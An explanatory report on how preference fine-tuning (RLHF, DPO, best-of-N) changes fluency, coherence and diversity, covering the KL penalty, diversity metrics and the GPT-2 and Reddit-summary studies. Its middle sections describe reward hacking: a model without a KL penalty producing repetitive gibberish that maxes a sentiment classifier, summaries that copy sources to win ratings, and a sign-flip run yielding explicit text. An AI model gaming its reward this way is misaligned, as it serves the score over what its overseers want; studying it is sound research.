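# How preference fine-tuning changes the fluency, coherence and diversity of language model text

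## How preference fine-tuning works and how text is measured

A large language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. It is first trained only to predict text from the web, books and similar sources. Preference fine-tuning is a later stage of training that uses judgements of which of two outputs is better. People usually make these judgements, though another model can make them instead. The training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output that the judges chose. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude went through this kind of training.

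Preference fine-tuning aims to raise the quality of text as judges see it, but it may also change other properties. Sentences may become more or less natural, texts may become more or less coherent, and a model that once gave many different answers to a question may come to give only one. Since 2019 researchers have measured all of these properties before and after training. Their results depend on how strongly the training optimizes for the judgements and on how they measure the text, so this report describes the training and the measures before the findings.

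### From base model to PPO

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used preference fine-tuning to train models to summarise Reddit posts. They started with a base model, which has learned only to predict text and may well continue a post instead of summarising it. To correct this, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the summaries that posters wrote of their own posts. Imitation limits the quality of the model's summaries, because SFT trains it to reproduce careless summaries just as much as good ones.

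The next step therefore brings in comparisons. Hired labellers read a post with two summaries and marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one was better than the other. From these labels the researchers trained a reward model, which is a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r(x,y) for a post x and a summary y. The numbers get their meaning from the Bradley–Terry model of preference, under which the probability that a person prefers summary y₁ to summary y₂ is

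P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two summaries have equal scores, each is expected to win half of the judgements, and a summary that scores 1 point higher than another is expected to win about 73%. Training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the labelled pairs, where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. Because this loss depends only on the difference between scores, the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

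The last step is reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). A copy of the SFT model writes a summary, and the reward model scores the finished text. PPO then adjusts the copy's parameters to make the summary's tokens more probable if it scored higher than a separate network predicted, and less probable if it scored lower. Stiennon and colleagues ran a million such episodes. The full process of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and applying reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

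If the score were the only target, the model could drift to any text on which the reward model happens to output a high number, including text unlike anything a labeller ever judged. The training objective therefore contains a KL penalty, and the reward for a summary becomes

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y in response to x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model does. If training has made y more probable, the log ratio is positive and the reward is reduced. Averaged over the model's own outputs, the log ratio is the KL divergence from the SFT model, which measures how far apart the two distributions are in units called nats. The coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the reward per nat. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 for their main runs, and Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues kept that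 value in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). A lower β lets the model move further from the SFT model to increase its reward. KL divergence has therefore become the usual measure of optimisation pressure.

### How much variety the KL penalty protects

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, and it acts as an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over many outputs, which should make the model less likely to collapse onto a single answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also wrote, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, that the penalty maintains diversity. One can calculate how much diversity it maintains.

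For a single prompt, the training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Write Z for the sum of π_SFT(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible outputs, and define a distribution

π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z.

The objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, which is the SFT model's distribution with each output reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward.

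Because of the exponential, a small difference in reward can produce a large difference in probability. Suppose the SFT model gives two answers to a prompt equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher. With β = 0.05, the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer at the optimum are e^(0.2/0.05) = e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so it makes up about 98% of samples. A larger β would make the split more even.

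| β | Odds for the better answer | Its share of samples | KL divergence from SFT (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 22,000 to 1 | over 99.99% | 0.69 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.2 means that only 55% of judgements favour the higher-reward answer. The split of samples matches this split of opinion only at β = 1. At β = 0.05, the model produces that answer 98% of the time. The penalty does little to prevent this, because moving from an even split to 98% raises the average reward by 0.096 and adds a penalty of 0.030.

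GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. They also noted that when two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the odds between the answers stay where the SFT model put them, whatever the value of β. If one of two answers with equal rewards was ten times as common before training, it remains ten times as common at the optimum. To become equally likely at β = 0.05, the rarer answer would need a reward advantage of 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12.

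There is an argument on the other side. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* contains a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, and it starts from an identity that is useful in its own right:

−KL(π‖π_SFT) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_SFT(y).

H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model, which grows as its outputs spread out, and the sum is the average log-probability of its outputs under the starting model. Some later training objectives weight these two terms separately. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also shows that the optimum gives every answer some probability above zero, provided the starting model did. This guarantee is correct but weak. In the example both answers survive, but one has a probability of only 2%, so a user who asked ten times would probably never see it. Training moves the model towards π*, but a real run may stop well short of it, so the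 formula shows only the direction of the change and cannot replace a measurement.

### DPO and best-of-N

RLHF requires a reward model and a great deal of sampling during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without both and aims at the same optimum. The trick is to read the formula for π* backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes

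r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)] + β log Z.

Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it sums over every possible output. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z cancels. The probability of a human preference then depends on nothing except the language model and its starting point, so one can fit the language model to the preference labels directly. For a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l the loss is

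−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_SFT(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_SFT(y_l|x)]).

Each update raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, and the updates are largest for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When the preference pairs came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first trained on the preferred outputs alone and used the resulting model as the starting point.

The DPO loss has no separate penalty. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the constraint is implicit in the reference to the starting model. The earlier calculation for two answers therefore still applies. If 55% of judges favour one answer, a model that fits those judgements perfectly at β = 0.05 again reaches odds of e⁴. DPO differs in that its loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so the loss also falls when both outputs become less probable, as long as the rejected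 one drops further. The lost probability then goes to outputs that no judge has compared.

Best-of-N involves no further training. The SFT model writes N outputs and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Kirk and colleagues used N = 16. They included the method to separate two possible causes of changes in the text. If best-of-N and RLHF change the text in the same way, the reward model is the likely cause, and if only RLHF does, the likely cause is the reinforcement learning. Best-of-N takes more compute to run because the model must write N outputs for every answer the user sees.

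Best-of-N narrows the output too. With the two equally likely answers from before, the worse one is returned only if all N draws produce it, so with six draws the better answer makes up 98% of the output. Only the ranking of the rewards matters, not the size of the gap between them. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as probable as it was under the SFT model, whereas an exponential optimum has no such fixed cap.

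### Fluency, coherence and preference

Text quality has several components that can change separately. Fluency is whether each sentence is grammatical and natural. Coherence is whether the text as a whole fits together and is easy to follow. Three flawless sentences about unrelated subjects are fluent but incoherent, while hurried notes by someone who knows the subject can be coherent but not fluent. Overall preference is a judge's verdict on everything at once, including accuracy and coverage, so a rise in preference does not by itself show which components improved.

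Human ratings are the most direct way to separate fluency from coherence. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to score summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and defined coherence as how easy the summary is to read on its own. They had no separate scale for fluency, so a clumsy sentence would presumably have lowered the coherence score. Dialogue researchers often score the two separately. In *Dialogue Distillation* (2020), three annotators rated each exchange from 0 to 2 on both fluency and coherence. Coherence there meant that the reply made sense as an answer to the previous message, so a fluent reply could still score zero for coherence. Because the summarization and dialogue literatures define coherence differently, their coherence scores are not directly comparable.

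The standard measure of overall preference is the win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's output to another's. Win rates are easier to collect than scores on a scale because judges don't have to agree on what a 5 means. However, they don't measure how much better the preferred output is, and they depend entirely on the opponent. A 90% win rate against a model that barely follows instructions means something different from a 90% win rate against a competent writer. The opponent can vary even within one study. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared summaries with human-written references, but open-ended answers with those of the base model.

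Since 2023 the judge has often been another language model. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4 the post, the human summary and the model's summary, and asked which summary was better. They checked its choices against human preferences before relying on them. Model judges are cheap and consistent, but GPT-4 was itself trained with preference fine-tuning, so it may favour the kind of text that the training under study encourages.

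Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and computing it doesn't require a judge. The model assigns each token a probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If every token gets a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Researchers use perplexity as a rough proxy for fluency because garbled text has high perplexity. But perplexity is also very low for text that repeats one sentence over and over, because the repetition soon becomes predictable, and apt but unusual phrases raise it.

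Using the SFT model to measure perplexity creates another problem, because RLHF already rewards low perplexity under that model. The second term in the identity for the KL penalty is the average log-probability of the tuned model's outputs under the SFT model, which is perplexity in another form. Low perplexity therefore shows mainly that the penalty worked, and a different scoring model gives a more independent check.

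### Measures of variety

Diversity is a property of a set of outputs, not of a single text. Each of the four measures below takes a set and returns a number, and each responds to a different feature of the set: wording, meaning, logical relations, or the number of distinct alternatives.

The oldest approach counts words. The Distinct score divides the number of different tokens, N, by the total number of tokens, C. Longer texts get lower scores for no good reason, because every additional word adds to the total but adds to the distinct count only if it is new. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaced the denominator with the number of distinct tokens one would expect by chance. If all C tokens were random draws from a vocabulary of V words, a given word would be absent with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C. The expected number of distinct words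 is then V times one minus that probability, and the expectation-adjusted distinct score is

EAD = N / (V·[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

In practice researchers apply the formula to n-grams, sequences of n tokens, and average the results for n from 1 to 5.

The correction is strong for large sets and almost absent for small ones. With the 30,522-token vocabulary that Liu and colleagues used, 500 summaries of 40 tokens each give a total of 20,000 tokens and a denominator of about 14,700. Sixteen such summaries of one post give a total of 640 and a denominator of about 633, so EAD is within about 1% of the old score. Real language repeats common words much sooner than random draws would, so on small sets EAD still tends to fall as texts get longer. Liu and colleagues also found in their own tests that EAD declined with length on text from Twitter, and they advised checking its behaviour on the training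 data before using it.

Two outputs can mean the same thing but share almost no words, so embedding diversity compares outputs by meaning. A sentence encoder (Sentence-BERT or a successor) converts each output into a vector, having been trained to give texts of similar meaning vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Embedding diversity is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of outputs. It is zero when every output has the same vector and near 1 when the outputs are unrelated in meaning.

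NLI diversity uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues ran a classifier over each pair of outputs in both directions and subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment. The diversity score is one minus the average of these differences. A set of outputs that all entail one another scores 0, a set of logically unrelated outputs scores 1, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments. Because such classifiers learned from single sentences, Karouzos and colleagues matched the sentences of two outputs by position, whereas Kirk and colleagues sampled sentences from each output. Scores from the two procedures are therefore not interchangeable. A high score can also indicate errors, since at least one of two contradictory summaries of the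 same post is probably wrong.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, converts similarity into a count. Ecologists describe a forest by its effective number of species: ten species in equal numbers count as ten, but ten species of which one makes up nearly the whole forest count as little more than one. For n outputs, one writes down the n × n table K of their pairwise similarities, with 1 on the diagonal, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the resulting matrix are never negative and add up to 1, so one can treat them as the shares of n species. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

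Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

It runs from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common.

For two outputs with a similarity of 0.8, the similarity table divided by two has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325, and e^0.325 is about 1.38, so the pair counts as about 1.38 different outputs. The same pair has an embedding diversity of 0.2, which is harder to picture.

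The Vendi score also reflects growing variety better than average dissimilarity does. If a large sample divides evenly among two, four or eight wholly different answers, the average dissimilarity rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles each time. For the two answers that training had pushed to 98% and 2%, assuming they have nothing in common, the score is 1.09, against 2 before training. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) defines and interprets the score the same way. Karouzos and colleagues computed the score from the same cosines as their embedding diversity, and they warned that agreement between the two is therefore expected and is not independent confirmation.

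None of these metrics measures quality. A model that produced random words would score very well on both EAD and the Vendi score, so Friedman and Dieng recommended using their Vendi score alongside a quality measure.

It remains to choose the set. Per-input diversity asks how much the outputs differ when one prompt is sampled many times. Kirk and colleagues, whose study brought these measures into research on RLHF, drew K = 16 outputs for each of N = 500 prompts. With D for any of the measures and Oᵢ for the outputs to prompt i,

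per-input diversity = (1/N) Σ D(Oᵢ).

Across-input diversity is D applied once to a collection of 500 outputs, one from each prompt. A model that gives every question its own fixed answer has no per-input diversity but may still have high across-input diversity. If across-input diversity falls, the model has begun to write the same way whatever the prompt, for instance by opening every reply with the same compliment.

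### Length, temperature and the starting point

Length is the most familiar of three features of an experiment that can change these numbers for reasons that have little to do with preferences. A longer summary has room for more of the post, so labellers may prefer it just because it covers more, and a reward model trained on their choices passes this bias on. Stiennon and colleagues kept only human summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and also compared systems after controlling for length. Diversity scores also need to be controlled for length, especially EAD on small sets.

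Sampling temperature also affects measured diversity and is easier to overlook. Before drawing a token, the program divides the log-probabilities by a temperature T. At T = 1 it uses the model's own probabilities, and lower values favour the most likely tokens. At T = 0 it always takes the most likely token, so per-input diversity is zero for any model. Lowering the temperature can also make two models look further apart. If each of the two answers in the earlier example were a single token, lowering T from 1 to 0.6 would leave the SFT model's even split unchanged but raise the tuned model's odds from 55 to 1 to nearly 800 to 1. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity at T = 1, and Karouzos and colleagues at T = 0.6 with the least probable tokens removed. Stiennon and colleagues judged quality at T = 0. A quality score from T = 0 and a diversity score from T = 1 are measured on different text,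 even when both come from the same model.

The measured loss of diversity also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Kirk and colleagues compared the RLHF model with the SFT model, while Karouzos and colleagues started from the base model and measured the loss at every stage. The choice matters because SFT can also reduce diversity, since it teaches the model to imitate a narrower body of text than it was first trained on. Suppose, with invented figures, that embedding diversity is 0.40 in the base model, 0.25 after SFT and 0.20 after preference fine-tuning. Diversity has then fallen by 20% from the SFT model but by 50% from the base model, with most of the latter fall occurring during SFT.

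## GPT-2 in 2019: training with and without a KL penalty

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), a paper from OpenAI, combined most of the methods described above. The researchers tuned GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters, on the choices of hired labellers, who saw a prompt with four possible outputs and picked the best. The reward model therefore used a four-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability of picking an output is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four. The tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a given style or to summarise a text. The researchers also trained models with no KL penalty and included samples of their output in the paper.

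### Two styles, with the penalty

For the style tasks, the model received 32 to 64 tokens from a book and generated 24 more. In one task, labellers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation, and in the other, the most vividly descriptive. Before any preference training, the team trained GPT-2 further on the same collection of books and built in a temperature of 0.7, so the starting model's text was already less varied than it would have been with unadjusted probabilities.

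They adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 nats for sentiment. β rose by at most 2% per step when the divergence was above its target and fell when it was below. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable under the tuned model as under the starting model. Over 24 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token, so many small shifts in word choice are enough to produce a divergence of this size.

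Labellers preferred the model tuned on 5,000 human comparisons to the untuned one on 88% of passages for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Each figure comes from 1,024 passages, with three labellers voting on each. More data hardly mattered, as the 5,000-comparison models still won 48% and 47% of the time against models trained on 20,000.

These win rates measure style. The sentiment instructions told labellers to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, but did not mention grammar or whether the continuation fitted the story. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

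Nearly all of the tuned model's printed sentiment continuations are normal English, with an occasional slip such as "He's a good heart man." Their content is narrower than the untuned model's. The researchers printed three random continuations from each model for each of three passages, and seven of the tuned model's nine mention a smile or someone smiling, compared with none of the untuned model's nine. Nine samples are far too few to measure diversity, but they suggest that across-input diversity can fall while sentences stay fluent and raters are pleased.

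### What the model wrote without the penalty

The runs without a penalty took their reward from a classifier instead of human ratings. Ziegler and colleagues had trained the classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and the reward was the log odds that a text was positive. When sampled twice on each of three unrelated passages, the tuned model produced the same string all six times. The string includes "These These These sound flowed instantly easily", with "easily" repeated several more times. The average reward was about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

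The collapse needs no bug or unusual setting, only the ordinary steps of training:

1. The model samples continuations, and those with more positive words score higher. PPO makes their tokens more probable.
2. The classifier learned from real reviews, so it had little occasion to learn that a pile of cheerful adverbs is not praise. Dropping the grammar between the positive words costs nothing and leaves room for more of them.
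3. A string that scores well after one passage also scores well after another, because the positive words outweigh whatever came before. The model can then ignore the passage.
4. Any output that scores below the expected level loses probability. As one string comes to dominate the samples, the model tries fewer alternatives, and training has less chance of finding a better one.

A rough calculation shows why the penalty prevents this. Suppose the starting model gives each token of the gibberish a probability of 1 in 10,000. A 24-token string then has a log-probability of about −221, so a model that always writes it has a KL divergence of 221 nats. At β = 0.15 the penalty is 33 points, far more than the string's reward of 8 points. For a fluent, cheerful continuation at 10 nats, the penalty is only 1.5 points.

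Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, set to target 30 nats. If that is the entropy of a whole continuation, it is equivalent to about three and a half equally likely choices per token, which is a lot of variety. The six samples from that run all differ, but they are all gibberish and all contain "Love this ride instantly".

Unlike the KL penalty, the entropy bonus has no term for how probable an output is under the starting model. The optimal policy therefore gives each output a probability proportional to exp(r/β), so two sequences with the same reward r are equally probable even if only one is English. Nearly all possible sequences from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens are nonsense. The entropy bonus can keep outputs different from one another, but it doesn't favour readable ones, as the starting-model term does.

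Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, called this failure distribution collapse and argued that it follows from the objective itself. Average reward is highest when the model puts all probability on the single best output, so any probability on a second-best output lowers it. Even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would cause this collapse. They listed reports of lower fluency and diversity from translation, dialogue, story generation and other tasks.

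Their argument explains the loss of diversity better than the loss of fluency. With a perfect reward, the model would still end up producing only one output, but that output would presumably be well written. Fluency is lost when the reward model gives high scores to text unlike anything in its training data, and maximising the reward leads the model to produce such text. Both problems occurred together in the GPT-2 runs, so they are easy to mistake for a single problem.

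Less extreme settings gave results in between. In tests with a smaller, 124-million-parameter GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the model move further from its starting point raised its reward and made its text less natural.

More recent experiments confirm that training needs some restraint, but it doesn't have to be a KL penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), unrestrained training usually gave only a modest gain over the SFT model, while a KL penalty raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 26.3% to 52.8%. Gradient regularisation without a KL penalty did better still. In *Kevin* (2025), a model trained to write code for graphics processors also produced nonsensical and repetitive outputs. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 made its reward level off, but limiting the size of the gradient at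 each update worked.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling throughout training without a KL penalty. Adding one preserved some of the starting model's diversity but lowered accuracy in training.

A weak penalty does not always produce gibberish. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which rewarded factual accuracy, a model trained with β = 0.001 wrote brief, uninformative answers, since making fewer claims reduced the number of false ones. Tripling β was enough to keep the answers informative.

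### Summaries that copied

For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, named after the label ("too long; didn't read") that posters put before their own summaries. They collected up to 60,000 four-way comparisons for each dataset, gathering new ones as the model changed. They trained the main models with RLHF directly from GPT-2, without SFT, and kept the KL penalty on throughout, with β set to 0.03 for Reddit and 0.1 for news.

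Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The model achieved this mostly by copying. On Reddit, 71% of its sentences came word for word from the post, and on news, 98% came word for word from the article. Labellers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

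Each table cell gives the Reddit result first and the news result second. The copying rates come from the sentence-novelty figures in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The accuracy counts come from the researchers' own judgements of 30 summaries per dataset.

| Summary | Sentences copied whole | Accurate, out of 30 | How often labellers preferred the RLHF model to it |
|---|---|---|---|
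| GPT-2, untuned | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| SFT | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| SFT, then RLHF | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| RLHF alone | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | – |
| Human reference | 1% / 3% | – | 96% / 84% |
| First three sentences | all | – | 45% / 40% |

In their text, Ziegler and colleagues reported the copying model's accuracy on the two datasets as 90% and 95%, but their counts give 87% and 97%. Each figure is based on 30 summaries, so one judgement moves it by about three points, and the difference between the datasets means little. The gap in accuracy between copying and paraphrasing is much larger. The models that paraphrased wrote summaries that read naturally but were frequently wrong, because they swapped names or merged sentences into something false.

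Copied sentences are as fluent as the human writing they come from and usually true to their source, which largely explains why training favoured copying. The instructions told labellers to mark down information that did not appear in the text, but did not tell them to mark down copying. When untuned GPT-2 happened to copy, the result was accurate, so training reinforced copying.

The model was somewhat selective about what it copied. It copied the first three words of 28% of Reddit posts, but did so for only 0.2% of those that began with a filler such as "hi" or "okay". Untuned GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so the model may not have learned this from the labellers.

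The researchers themselves considered the human references accurate and better at capturing the overall message, so accuracy doesn't explain why the references lost. OpenAI attributed the result to haste, because labellers wanted to work quickly and checking whether a summary copies is much faster than checking whether it is good. The agreement figures fit this explanation. On Reddit summaries, two labellers picked the same best option out of four 46% of the time, compared with 38% for a labeller and a researcher and 61% for two researchers. We would expect this pattern if labellers shared a shortcut that the researchers didn't use. The evidence is weak, though, because the margins of error are wide and the paper's running text gives 46% as the figure for researcher–labeller pairs.

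Labellers' preference for copied text is also partly explained by poor reference summaries. One Reddit poster's summary of their own post reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a labeller need not be careless to prefer three sentences copied from that post. In their 2020 follow-up, Stiennon and colleagues supervised labellers more closely and found that they still preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the references. The researchers judged this reasonable because many references left out a key point or added information absent from the article. When human references vary this much in quality, a high win rate against them is a poor measure of how well a model writes.

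The copying model provides almost no evidence about fluency. Its sentences are good because journalists and Reddit users wrote them. The model that had SFT before RLHF is a fairer test because it mostly wrote its own sentences. Labellers preferred the copying model to it on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles, so optimising for their choices favoured copied sentences over new ones.

It is uncertain how readily the copying appears. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) closely reproduced the learning curves of the style tasks but had trouble reproducing the copying. Reward rose, but the summaries looked overfitted. The engineers relied on a single slow, expensive run and described the training as brittle. Their style runs also depended heavily on details of the code. With a different version of the same optimiser, a larger GPT-2 made more aggressive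 early updates, and in one run the KL divergence reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6.

### A flipped sign

One of the GPT-2 runs had a bug, introduced while reorganising the code, that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text. Reversing the whole objective, r − β log(π/π_SFT), gives −r + β log(π/π_SFT), which rewards the model for moving away from normal English.

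But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model ended up receiving −r − β log(π/π_SFT). The penalty worked as before and only the preferences were reversed. OpenAI never published the exact details. Writer's *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* suggests that one deleted minus sign could have affected both the penalty and the combined reward, reversing the penalty twice and so restoring its original sign.

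Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low. With the sign of the reward reversed, the worst-rated text earned the most reward, and the model soon wrote only explicit text, even after innocent openings. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues described the output as not gibberish but "maximally bad". They suggested giving labellers a way to halt a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can.

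The run without the penalty produced unreadable text that scored almost perfectly on the reward. This run, with the penalty intact and the reward reversed, produced readable text with the content labellers had most wanted to avoid. In this set-up, the penalty controlled fluency and the reward controlled content, so one could fail without the other. Fluency did not ensure variety, since the explicit text was always of one kind.

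A measure of fluency would therefore not have revealed the bug. Perplexity under the starting model would probably have looked normal, because the penalty was still keeping it low. The KL divergence would probably have looked normal too. Engineers now watch it during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, according to RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, but there was no reason to expect an unusually large value here. Anyone who read a few of the samples would have noticed the problem at once.

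## Reddit summaries in 2020: human ratings as optimisation increases

In *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues used preference fine-tuning to train larger models to summarise Reddit posts, a year after labellers' choices had trained GPT-2 to copy. They changed the scale and the labelling but kept nearly the same method. In the published conference reviews, two of the four reviewers found little or nothing new in the technique, though both valued the experiments. The researchers also trained a series of models with progressively weaker KL penalties and had people rate the summaries, which shows what happens to text when optimisation for a reward goes too far.

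### More careful labels

The researchers started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept 123,169. They dropped duplicates, long posts, posts from specialist forums, and posts whose own summaries were not 24 to 48 tokens long. About two thirds of the remaining posts concern relationships, and many of those ask for advice.

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, so they had less reason to rush than the labellers of 2019. Before reading a post, the contractors wrote down what they thought each summary meant. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already known the story. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, sent contractors feedback on their disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers.

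The resulting dataset has 64,832 comparisons. On pairs of summaries from one small SFT model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Over the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time, so a researcher would have reversed about a quarter of the labels the reward model learned from.

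### How much the ratings rose

Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the posters' own on 61% of posts, and the larger model's on about 70%. For an SFT model ten times the size of the smaller RLHF model, the figure was 43%.

A model that imitated the references perfectly would win about half of its comparisons with them, so the SFT result is roughly what imitation should produce. Labellers gave the top score for overall quality, 7, to 45% of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, 20% of those from the SFT model of the same size and 23% of the references.

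In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a forum thread about the paper, a commenter pointed out that the final raters were apparently the same people whose choices had trained the reward model. A model tuned to their taste should do well with them. On these final comparisons, researchers agreed with labellers 73% of the time, as often as labellers agreed with one another, which is some evidence that the labellers' taste was not peculiar to them. But the researchers had trained the labellers, and nobody tested whether ordinary Reddit readers would make the same choices.

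The commenter also wanted to see an SFT model trained on summaries written by the labellers. Stiennon and colleagues left this out because collecting enough good examples would have been too expensive. The gap between 61% and 43% could therefore come from the RLHF model's different training method, its better training data, or both, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Coverage and coherence

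Separate ratings for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality show where the improvement came from. Coverage is how much of the important information the summary includes, and accuracy is whether its statements match the post. Under the rating instructions, a coherent summary was easy to understand and free of English errors, with understanding mattering more than grammar. A score of 4 meant mistakes or confusing phrasing made the summary a bit hard to follow, and 7 meant it was perfectly clear.

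RLHF models scored higher than SFT models on all four scales, with the largest gain on coverage and a small gain on coherence. According to the appendix, which plots average coherence without giving the numbers, every model scored high on coherence, and coverage correlated closely with overall quality.

The individual ratings published for three Reddit posts illustrate the difference. Each cell gives the scores for the three posts in order.

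| Summary | Coverage | Accuracy | Coherence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 6.7B | 3, 2, 5 | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 2, 2, 6 |
| SFT, 6.7B | 3, 2, 7 | 5, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 3, 2, 7 |
| RLHF, 1.3B | 5, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 5, 7, 7 |
| RLHF, 6.7B | 6, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 6, 7, 7 | 5, 7, 7 |
| Human reference | 6, 7, 7 | 7, 4, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 6, 6, 7 |

Between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models, average coverage rises from 4.0 to 6.7 with RLHF, while average coherence falls from 7.0 to 6.7. The fall comes from a single point on one summary and means nothing by itself. It matters more that the SFT summaries were already near the maximum for coherence, so the scale could have shown a serious decline but little improvement. For the second post, for example, the SFT model more or less repeated the title, in which an 18-year-old wonders how to read a relationship. That sentence is clear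 but leaves out almost everything in the post, so it scored 7 for coherence and 2 for coverage.

Unlike the 2019 models, these models did not raise coverage by copying more. The researchers measured copying as the longest sequence of word pairs that appears in the same order in both the summary and its post, with gaps allowed, as a fraction of all word pairs in the summary. This fraction fell from 48.9% for the larger SFT model to 46.0% after RLHF. For the smaller models it rose from 49.0% to 53.3%, still below the 61% to 76% of base models.

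### The effect of length

According to OpenAI, the labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models adapted to this and converged on the longest length allowed.

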